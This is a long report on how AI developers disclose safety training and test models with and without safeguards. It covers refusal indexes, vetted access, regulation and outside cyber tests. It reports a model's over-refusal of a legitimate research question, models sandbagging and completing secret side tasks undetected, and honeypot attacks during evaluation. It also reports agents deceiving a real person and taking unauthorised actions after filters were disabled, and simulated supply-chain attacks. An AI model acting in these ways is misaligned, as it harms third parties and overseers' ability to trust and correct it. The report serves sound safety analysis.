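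Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 answered, and Quick gave its report 75%. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85% at their highest settings, and DeepSeek's complete answer cost five cents, about twice as much as Opus 5.5's refusal. This was one question with one judge, but a safeguard that blocks material available elsewhere for five cents prevents little harm, and this one kept a researcher from using the model.

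### Refusals by the model and refusals by a filter

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced a Safety Index that covers models from many companies. The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when users try common jailbreak techniques. The score averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals. The harmful requests cover only things that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use.

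The index also distinguishes refusals by the model from refusals by the developer's interface. This matters because Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, with whatever filters the developer applies, and runs open-weight models on its own machines without filters. This setup imitates what a determined attacker could do in each case, but it means the headline score compares closed models and their filters with open-weight models alone.

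A product's overall refusal rate doesn't show how many requests the model refused and how many a filter blocked. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 harmful requests by itself, and a filter stops 25 of the remaining 30. A second model refuses 95 and has no filter. Both products have a refusal rate of 95%, but if someone stole the weights and ran the models without the filter, the first would refuse 70 requests and the second 95.

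Counting which layer stopped each request can understate how often the model itself would refuse, because a filter that reads requests first also blocks some that the model would have refused anyway. In the example, a filter in front of the first model might block 80 requests, leaving the model to refuse 15, although it would refuse 70 without the filter. To find out what a model does by itself, testers have to switch the filter off, as Anthropic did for its harmful-request tests. Outsiders can do this with open-weight models, but they depend on the developer for closed ones.

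Rerouting also makes Fable's harm scores harder to interpret, because an answer under Fable's name may have come from Opus 4.8, an older model. A low score could therefore reflect a combination of Fable's training, its classifiers, and Opus 4.8's training.

### Access for vetted users

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic also says it has expanded both verification programmes, to which organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in what the new system card discloses about training.

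The case for vetted access grows as the model becomes more useful to specialists. In a 16-hour exercise with Mythos 5.2, one group worked on bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that repeating the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, according to passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the card. The exercise also showed limits, since no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would count as reaching it.

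Customers can also use Mythos 5.1 indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for people to review. Claude Security is open to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers, but they can use the model only for the tasks the product is built to do.

For biology, OpenAI instead trained a separate model called GPT-Rosalind. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), that version is GPT-5.5 with further training for research in biology and drug discovery. OpenAI first gave access to trusted organisations with strong security and governance, and later to eligible organisations worldwide. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for university laboratories. The next version followed two weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026)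 covers vetting under one heading and the model's behaviour and system safeguards under another.

A Mythos customer therefore gets the public model with looser limits, while a Rosalind customer gets a model with extra training in the customer's field. Looser limits are simpler to maintain, and the developer can withdraw a permission without replacing the model. Extra training can make the model better at the work as well as less likely to refuse it, but the developer then has another set of weights to test and protect.

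Neither customer gets a helpful-only model. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 received the same model-level safety training as GPT-5.5. OpenAI does make models that are closer to helpful-only, at least for biology, and calls them "railfree". SecureBio tested a railfree variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no trained biological safeguards or biology classifiers. OpenAI has not released that variant.

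## What developers publish and withhold about safety training

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, but its main description of post-training is one sentence. Anthropic writes that after pre-training, the model underwent "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" to make it an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution. The June card for Fable 5 has almost the same sentence, with "substantial" in place of "rigorous".

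OpenAI and Google DeepMind also describe the behaviour they want from a model and publish their test results, but they disclose much less about the training meant to produce that behaviour. An outsider can learn how often Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding requests, but not how many examples of refusal it was trained on, who wrote them or what the graders rewarded.

### What the Fable 5.1 card reveals

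The card's section on training data and process takes up less than a page. Anthropic trained the model on public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It also hires crowd workers through outside companies to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. The passage on these workers omits how many there are and how many comparisons they made. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers published the number of comparisons they had collected and reported that about 20 people had produced most of them.

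Outside evaluators may receive versions of the model with harmlessness training, without it, or both, but the card's introduction doesn't explain how Anthropic makes the helpful-only version. In a footnote to the Fable 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that it never directly compared its helpful-only version with the final Mythos 5, though it expected the two to have similar dangerous capabilities. Readers could judge how reasonable that expectation was if they knew how Anthropic had made the helpful-only version.

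The tests get far more space, with about 80 pages of the Fable 5.1 card covering harmful requests, misuse of the model as an agent, and alignment. Anthropic includes unflattering results. For example, it reports that Mythos 5.1 went along with instructions to assert minor falsehoods more often than recent Claude models did. Readers can see that the model got worse in this respect, but without a description of the training, they can't tell what change might have caused it.

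Anthropic discloses more about training when something goes wrong. The card has a seven-page review of training data that covers how the model reasons about its graders, and cheating and lying in the simulated tasks that Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning. The Fable 5 card similarly reports that the model thought about its graders more as training went on. These passages are useful to other researchers, who may have the same problems, but the card never describes the training process as a whole.

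### Four developers compared

OpenAI spreads its information over several documents. The GPT-6 Astra system card has about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an outside project that compares such documents, but the card's training section has only one sentence on data. In it, OpenAI mentions "diverse datasets" and filtering to reduce personal information. Two months earlier, OpenAI named the sources of its data in the *GPT-5.6* card: the public internet, partners, users, human trainers and researchers.

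In its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, prepared under the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI reports data sizes by ticking one of three boxes. For both audio and video, it ticked the highest, "More than 1 million hours". A form like this can show what sort of material went into a model, but not how the developer taught it to refuse.

Other parts of the Astra card are more specific about safety. OpenAI taught the model its Model Spec with many worked examples. It also trained the model on attacks written by other models, including GPT-Red, to make it harder to jailbreak. The 2025 safe-completion paper gives the reward formula, but OpenAI wrote the paper for GPT-5 and may have changed the formula since.

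Google DeepMind's cards are shorter. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the architecture, training data and data processing. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promises more essential information than earlier cards. The earlier *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* card describes the post-training data in one sentence, as vetted instructions paired with responses, human preferences and examples of tool use. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) says the company uses supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to bring models into line with its content safety policies.

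*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a 2026 post by researchers at the company, reveals more about which stage of training makes Gemini safe. According to the summary in PulseAugur's *Google DeepMind*, the researchers found that versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning were about as safe as the production models. One reader replied that perhaps Google's post-training team was "just bad at safety RL". Readers could not have inferred this result from an official statement that lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning side by side. Olmo 3's larger Think model, by contrast, became much better at refusing jailbreaks during reinforcement learning.

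DeepSeek has given the fullest account of the four developers, in its 2025 paper on R1, though it has since released newer models such as V4 Pro. The paper describes four steps: fine-tuning on a few thousand worked examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, fine-tuning on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, and a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewards helpfulness and harmlessness. For the last step, DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe. The safety reward model scores R1's reasoning as well as its final answer, whereas the reward models in OpenAI's safe-completion method are given only the answer.

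| Item | Anthropic (Fable 5.1) | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 to 3.1) | DeepSeek (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written principles | Public constitution | Public Model Spec, with more detailed internal policies | Content safety policies | Safety guidelines for labelling answers |
| General method | Post-training towards the constitution | Reinforcement learning, worked examples of the Model Spec, training on attacks | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
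| Training data | Types of source | "Diverse datasets", plus size bands in the EU summary | Instructions with responses, human preferences, tool use | Counts for broad categories |
| Amount of safety data | No figure in the training section | No figure in the training section | No figure in the sentence on post-training data | 106,000 prompts for the safety reward model |
| Reward models and graders | Crowd workers' choices, and a review of problems with graders | Reward formula published for GPT-5 | Human preference data | Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety |
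| Order of steps | Pre-training, then post-training | Alignment work at every stage | Two post-training methods, and one study of their effects | Four steps in order |
| Intermediate and helpful-only models | Helpful-only version confirmed, with access for some testers | Anti-refusal method published for gpt-oss | Safety results for versions without reinforcement learning | R1-Zero released, an earlier model trained only on reasoning tasks |

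All four developers say more about what they want from their models than about the quantities of anything used to train them. Some information would take very little effort to add. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives the order of training in three sentences: pre-training, a middle stage to improve particular knowledge and skills, and then supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals". This description is vague, but it gives more information than the training section of the Fable 5.1 card.

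### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere have tried to measure this kind of disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

The score is based on 100 indicators covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and what happens after release. Companies earn little credit for general statements. AICatNews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that naming an ability such as text generation used to be enough, but a company must now list the abilities it specifically optimised during post-training. It must also publish the code and prompts behind a benchmark score so that others can reproduce it.

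Google's result for one indicator shows how strict the scoring is. When asked how it acquires training data, Google said that it used most of the standard industry methods. It also described the data, in a passage that includes the Gemini 2.5 card's sentence on post-training almost word for word. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* scores this answer 0 because Google described its data without stating which methods it used to acquire it.

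Part of the fall from 58 to 40 is probably due to the tougher indicators and the addition of companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. But some companies did become less open. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its report and model card for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers asked about its public commitments.

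The index is at best a rough guide to safety training. It lists four subjects that the whole industry is opaque about: training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects on society. Only the first has much to do with how a model learns to refuse. A company could score high without publishing any examples of refusals, or score low despite having described its safety method well in a research paper.

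### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic went further than keeping a training method private when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It announced in the system card that the model would be less effective on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as work on pre-training pipelines, systems for training across many machines, and specialised chip design. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but users wouldn't be told that the answers were less effective. By contrast, it openly passed risky cybersecurity and biology requests to an older model.

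Willison quoted the passage at length. The methods included prompt modification, which changes the text that reaches the model, and steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that a developer adds to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic said it worried that Claude would help other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's faster, without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. Building the ban into the product would keep Claude from helping the people most willing to break those terms.

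Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or say that it won't. Anthropic changed its mind within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it told Wired, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said it had chosen hidden limits so that it could release the model quickly with very few false alarms. It explained that users can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so making it robust takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower.

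In the revised card of 11 June, Anthropic describes a different safeguard for the same kinds of request. A classifier detects these requests. In Anthropic's apps, an Opus model then answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Through the main API, the request fails with a stated reason unless the developer has set up another model to take over.

The changelog lists these edits, so Anthropic didn't conceal that it had rewritten the card. But the new description replaced the old one, and anyone who wants the original wording now has to look for it in quotations like Willison's. The card still discusses the first version mainly in a section on model welfare, where Anthropic writes that it "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes had made the model fail repeatedly in its reasoning, with apparent distress, though Anthropic found no increase in this behavior in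 the version it launched.

If Anthropic keeps its training data private, testers can still measure what the finished model does, but deliberate, undisclosed limits on its performance at certain tasks make those measurements wrong. A researcher who tested Fable 5 on designing a training system might have reported the effect of a steering vector as a lack of skill. The 0.03% figure is not very reassuring, since those requests would have come disproportionately from people who build and study language models.

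Anthropic had at least announced the policy, which outsiders might otherwise have taken much longer to discover. Its argument about probing is also serious. But the company has since run visible safeguards while telling users roughly where they apply. On its help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic warns people doing offensive security work to expect frequent fallbacks. It also advises against using either model for professional biology research.

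### Competition and cost

Commercial advantage is the most obvious reason for secrecy. Prompts, human judgements and well-tested graders are expensive to produce, and a competitor could copy published ones almost for free. Developers already worry about distillation, in which competitors copy a model using only its outputs, and Fable 5 has a classifier meant to detect attempts at it.

Competition is a stronger reason to withhold methods for training mathematics or coding than methods for training refusal. A rival that learned how OpenAI reduces over-refusal would have a somewhat better product, but it would hardly catch up in ability, and the public would gain if more models handled dangerous requests well. OpenAI apparently accepted this when it published its safe-completion method. Bianchi and colleagues' results were similarly useful to everyone who fine-tunes small models. A developer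 could object that it can't publish safety training separately, because the same preference data and graders also make the model helpful. That is a fair reason to withhold the data, but not to withhold a description of it.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* offers some evidence that business incentives have a large effect on what developers disclose. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine for disclosing the resources that go into a model. Business customers may ask more questions before they buy. These companies may also have less to lose, since none of them develops any of the strongest models.

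Writing documentation also takes time. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists 16 Gemini-family cards dated between February and early November 2026, including one for Gemini 4 Argon. Referring readers to an older card, as Google did for Gemini 3.1 Pro, saves work when little has changed, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether the safety training changed. Lack of time is a poor excuse for leaving out basic quantities, because a team has to know what is in the mixture to run a training stage. DeepSeek and Ai2 both published a table of theirs.

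### What outsiders could check

The case for openness about training is strongest when a test result is hard to interpret without knowing how the model was trained. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a set of extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target, called a honeypot, in the surrounding test system. A well-behaved model should leave the honeypot alone even when it can't solve the exercise. With reasoning effort set to its highest level, GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attacked the honeypots in 55.4% of its attempts, and Astra never did.

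If OpenAI had trained Astra on similar honeypots, the zero would show only that the model had learned to recognise them. In an update six days after release, OpenAI said it had built no honeypot training tasks to target this test, though its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. This disclosure makes the result considerably more informative. OpenAI also says that half of the prompts in Astra's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model it had not used to create training data. Readers have to take the company's word for both claims, whereas anyone can search Olmo 3's training data for overlap with a test.

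A related argument for letting reviewers examine the training data and graders is that they might find hidden aims in a model. Someone inside a company, or an attacker with access to its data, could train a model to favour a particular group or to misbehave only in rare circumstances, and ordinary tests might never trigger the behaviour.

This argument has become stronger as models have become better at evading tests. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught when researchers instructed it to, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it has tested at completing secret side tasks undetected. Neither company reports that its model does this uninstructed in normal use. But if tests of behaviour become less reliable, evidence about how a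 model acquired its behaviour becomes more valuable. Such evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because reviewers could miss a few harmful examples among millions, and training can have effects that nobody would predict from reading the data.

Developers can share information privately with governments and chosen testers, which protects trade secrets and still allows some checking. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly rely on private disclosure, and argues that this alone can't create public trust. The report covers the effects of models after release, but private review also seems reasonable for the most sensitive material from safety training, such as the full text of the training data. There seems to be less reason to restrict the order of the training steps to private review.

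### Which details would help a misuser

Security is the remaining reason for secrecy, and Google has cited it for withholding details of its datasets. How well security justifies withholding a detail depends on the detail and on what a misuser has access to.

Most people can only send requests to a model that runs on the developer's computers. Jailbreaks that still work, the examples used to train a classifier, and the exact score at which it blocks a request would help them adjust a request until it got through. Knowing which signals lead OpenAI to flag a user as high-risk would help them avoid those signals. It helps them much less to know that flagged users get stricter limits, which OpenAI has already announced.

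The same people could do almost nothing with the number of refusal examples, the order of training steps or the formula for the reward. They can't repeat the training, and they can already find out how often the model refuses by asking it things. Publishing a constitution or a Model Spec carries little risk for the same reason. Detailed internal policies are a harder case, because people could use a precise rule about how much a model may reveal to work out how to get the most from it. What they get is safe if the rule is sound, but if the rule has a gap, publishing it would help attackers find the gap and everyone else report it.

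Somebody who has a model's weights could use a recipe for removing refusals. But Bowen and colleagues and OpenAI have already published such recipes, so an account of how Anthropic makes its helpful-only variant would probably add little. Releasing the variant's weights would be far more dangerous than describing how it was made.

Some training data is itself dangerous, such as the weapon-making instructions a developer uses to train a classifier, and anti-refusal training may produce more. Developers should not publish this data. Refusal data is mostly harmless by comparison, because it pairs a bad request with an answer that withholds the dangerous information. Anyone can download the refusals that Ai2 used to train Olmo 3.

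## Testing with and without safeguards: the 2025 reporting proposal and outside access

A developer can tell outsiders a good deal about a model's safety without publishing any training data, by reporting the results of two kinds of tests. Testing the model without safeguards shows what it is able to do, and testing it with safeguards shows how much of that ability an ordinary user could access. In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues, four researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI, argued that companies should have to report both results.

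Few companies did so at the time. Google's published tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, and Google said refusals had become more frequent but gave no rate. For weapons-related tests, Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of Claude but did not state its refusal rate, and it published no results for the version with safeguards. Meta wrote one sentence about Llama 3.1 and weapons, without making clear which version it had tested. In Meta's cybersecurity tests, its models "without guardrails" still refused requests. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model included no safety tests. OpenAI came closest to the proposal, with detailed results for both versions of o1.

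### Four combinations of results

A post-mitigation test, run with safeguards on, shows whether they hold against the attacks the testers tried. Users will try other attacks, so the result is a lower limit on the harm someone could do. A pre-mitigation test estimates what an attacker would get if the safeguards failed completely.

Safeguards can fail even when a chatbot refuses reliably, because somebody may find a new jailbreak or steal the weights. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples without having its weights. In early 2025, Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restricting the examples, and Bowen and colleagues thought this made its refusals trivial to remove. Users can fine-tune an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation.

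Bowen and colleagues combine the two tests into four cases.

| Ability without safeguards | Behaviour with safeguards | What follows for release |
|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Refuses reliably | Probably safe as an online service, and even with public weights |
| Not dangerous | Often complies | Possibly safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
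| Dangerous | Refuses reliably | Possibly safe as a restricted online service. The developer should keep the weights private, guard them against theft, and offer fine-tuning only with very reliable safeguards |
| Dangerous | Often complies | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

Either test alone can lead to the wrong decision. Someone who saw only refusal rates might approve a model with dangerous knowledge for public download because it refuses well, although anyone could then train the refusals away. They might also hold back a model that tries to answer everything but knows nothing dangerous. A regulator who saw only the capability results could not tell whether a dangerous model refuses well enough to be sold as a service.

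### The chemistry demonstration

Bowen and colleagues applied the scheme to four then-prominent models that are now obsolete. Companies keep the versions without safeguards private for safety reasons, so the researchers had to estimate dangerous ability from the released models.

They did this with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Ai2 also used on Olmo 3. The questions cover knowledge that could be useful for weapons but are mild enough that the released models almost never refused to answer. A score on them is therefore a lower limit on what the model knows.

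To measure compliance, the researchers needed requests that a model should refuse. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones, then kept only the 39 that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe. They used a language model to judge whether each answer was a refusal.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
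| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

On chemistry knowledge alone, o1 and GPT-4o look equally risky. If a score of 60% is dangerous, both models know too much. o1 might still be acceptable as an online service, but OpenAI should have strengthened GPT-4o's safeguards before releasing it at all. At that limit, Claude and Gemini might have been safe even with public weights. If the limit is 80%, none of the four is dangerous, but GPT-4o's compliance is a reason to worry about OpenAI's future models.

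The outcome therefore depends mostly on the chosen limit, and the researchers did not claim to know the right one. Their appendix suggests that 60% would have been very strict, since Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights were already public, scored 64% on the same questions. A multiple-choice score also doesn't directly measure the ability to make anything, which is why later tests ask people to write plans or have the model carry out long tasks.

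The compliance figures are rough too. With 39 requests, 10–15% is four to six answers, so any differences among o1, Claude and Gemini could be chance, though the gap between them and GPT-4o is too large to be. The automated judge also made mistakes. In a related test, it counted one small Llama model as refusing 84% of the requests, but the model was also scored as answering 18% correctly, which adds up to more than 100%.

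The demonstration illustrates the argument, which is all Bowen and colleagues wanted from it. Their workaround has a limit that matters more in 2026 than it did then. An examiner can test a model's knowledge of chemistry with innocent-sounding questions, but can only find out whether it can break into a company's network by having it try, and a model with working safeguards should stop. To test abilities like this, outsiders need the developer to turn the safeguards off.

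### Objections to reporting both

Bowen and colleagues argue that safety tests should help people plan, as well as show that a model is safe. If an incapable model refuses badly, its developer knows to improve the refusals before the next model. Even when a capable model refuses well, the developer needs to know how much damage someone could do by stealing it. This is a reply to people who think a developer needs only one good argument for safety, like the "safety case" used in other fields of engineering, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. On their view, the developer could stop testing after showing either that its model is incapable of serious harm or that the model reliably refuses to cause it.

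This reply is stronger for capable models than for incapable ones. A safety argument based on refusals fails if somebody gets around them, and only a pre-mitigation test shows what the model can do in that case. For an incapable model, the post-mitigation test just gives early warning of a problem. But that test is easy to run, since anyone who can use the public model can measure how often it refuses.

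A more fundamental objection is that capability tests understate what a model can do, because someone may later find a better prompt or connect the model to better tools. Searching for such improvements is called elicitation, and the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* treats it as essential to measuring risk. Bowen and colleagues agree and recommend treating every score as a lower limit, with a safety margin on top. A lower limit can show that a model is dangerous but never quite that it is safe, so the two cases in their scheme that begin with "not dangerous" are less secure than the other two. If someone finds a better prompt a year after a model's weights are made public, the developer cannot take them back.

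The proposal also addresses misuse by people, not models that pursue their own aims. A model that deliberately did badly in a test would make the results with and without safeguards misleading. Bowen and colleagues agree that this problem calls for other kinds of test.

A helpful-only model made just for reporting would also be a new target for theft. Bowen and colleagues would guard against this with restricted access and good security. The objection is weaker for companies that already make such models for their own tests, as Anthropic does, because they would have no new copy to protect.

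The 2025 reporting proposal also includes measures to make disclosure easier for companies with security concerns. At a minimum, a company would say publicly whether its model had crossed a given threshold, without giving scores. It would share methods and full results in confidence with a government body, which would publish a summary. Government testers would also have access to the version of the model without safeguards.

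### What the law requires

The European Union went furthest towards these recommendations. When Bowen and colleagues wrote, the second draft of its Code of Practice asked companies to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards. The EU published the final Code in July 2025. It is voluntary, and companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act in other ways, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Those duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, access to a model or its recall.

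The Code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. Its chairs expected it to apply to between 5 and 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), commits companies to assessing a model fully before they put it on the market. A company identifies the serious risks, analyses each one with methods that include model tests, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts the assessment again. A company that finds a dangerous ability therefore has to assess the model before and after adding safeguards, which is close to the aim of the 2025 proposal. Companies also have to run lighter tests during development at points they choose in advance, such as when training has used a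 certain amount of computing power.

These assessments go to the EU's AI Office, which has to protect confidential business information, so it may learn much more than the public does. Following the Code is also not conclusive proof that a company has complied with the Act.

The provisions more important to outside testers are in an appendix, which requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models and to give them adequate access. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists examples of adequate access, including access to the model's internal activations, its chain of thought, and the versions with the fewest safety measures. A company need not bring in evaluators if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could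 become a loophole, because few organisations have the skills and security to test a frontier model, and a company can influence how attractive the job is to them.

Another part of the appendix covers understated abilities. According to Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies must use the best available elicitation methods and reduce the chance that a model deceives its testers. This is close to Bowen and colleagues' answer to the second objection, but it also requires companies to make the lower limit as high as possible.

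California has been less specific. Bowen and colleagues noted that SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required reasonable care against critical harms without explicitly requiring both kinds of test. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far third parties were involved. The law lets developers choose their tests, so they can comply without reporting separate results for a model with and without safeguards.

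### The UK institute's test of December 2026

Access for outside testers has improved since early 2025, when Bowen and colleagues found that the main independent testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), mostly worked with the same model versions as customers. In 2026, OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models with safeguards turned off, in at least one case before release.

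On 1 December 2026, the institute reported that two models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far, built to test whether a model could break in by itself. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security than its predecessor and no deliberately planted way in. Security specialists had also reviewed the design, as they would for a real company.

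GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a test equipment fault unrelated to the model stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power.

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's earlier simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Within eight months, the best models had gone from breaking into a weakly defended network to reliably breaking into a well-defended one.

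A real attack would be harder in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup mistake gave the model a head start. The safeguards were off, so the test does not show that a customer could do the same with the public version. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

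A model tested with "safeguards off" is not necessarily helpful-only. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute writes that it tested the models with "cyber safeguards disabled", and in an earlier test of GPT-6 Astra it described turning off the cyber classifiers. Some trained refusals may have remained, as they did when Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on browser attacks. Refusals cannot have lowered the Astra results, because all 23 completed runs succeeded, but some of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures might have been refusals.

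In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra has the better safeguards, but the institute's results show that it would also do far more damage if they failed, so refusal rates alone are not enough to judge which model is safer.

In Bowen and colleagues' scheme, this puts Astra among the models that are dangerous but refuse well, which a company may offer as a restricted service while guarding the weights. The remaining 8.5% is a concern because an attacker can try many times. In addition to refusals, OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers high-risk.

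OpenAI's own assessment was consistent with the institute's result. OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk, "Critical", includes models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. The institute's clear result matters partly because it came from an outside body with no product to sell, whereas a company has commercial reasons to interpret its own results generously.

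### When a test reaches the real world

Turning safeguards off also leaves everyone the model can reach without that protection. On 28 July 2026, the AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine cyber test. The institute's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unauthorised action by AI agents against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters to see the most they could do.

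The institute said it had never seen a model deceive a real person so severely without being prompted to deceive. Its technical report named five factors that may have contributed, and Pinsent Masons singles out one of them, the disabled safeguards. How much the safeguards mattered compared with the other four factors is unclear. But classifiers that block attacks a model carries out for a customer would also have blocked some attacks that a model began by itself.

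The institute later tested whether GPT-6 Astra would stray in this way, using language models to simulate the whole scenario so that no action had any effect outside the test. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The classifiers were off again, this time to let the institute see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened. A simulation is much safer, though the results depend on how realistic it is.

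Bowen and colleagues propose restricting access to prevent theft, but this would not have prevented the July incident, because the people running the test were authorized to run it. Testers also need to control what the model can reach.

### Theft and misuse by insiders

A thief who can copy weights may gain only a little more from a helpful-only model than from the version with refusals. Bowen and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B refused 6% of a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 85% for the original, and both scored 64% on the chemistry questions. A thief with the skill and hardware to run a frontier model could probably reduce its refusals in a similar way. A company would therefore be making a mistake if it guarded its ordinary model less carefully than its helpful-only one.

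The EU's Code commits companies to protecting their models and physical infrastructure against theft and unauthorised access throughout a model's life (quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Risk Treatment*, 2025). This commitment is not limited to the most dangerous version of a model. Companies must also state which kinds of attacker their security is meant to stop.

A helpful-only model makes much more difference to someone who can send it requests but cannot copy or retrain it, such as an employee with a login or a hacker who has taken over an employee's account. That person can get help from the helpful-only model with a plain request, but would have to get past trained refusals, classifiers and account monitoring to get the same help from the public model.

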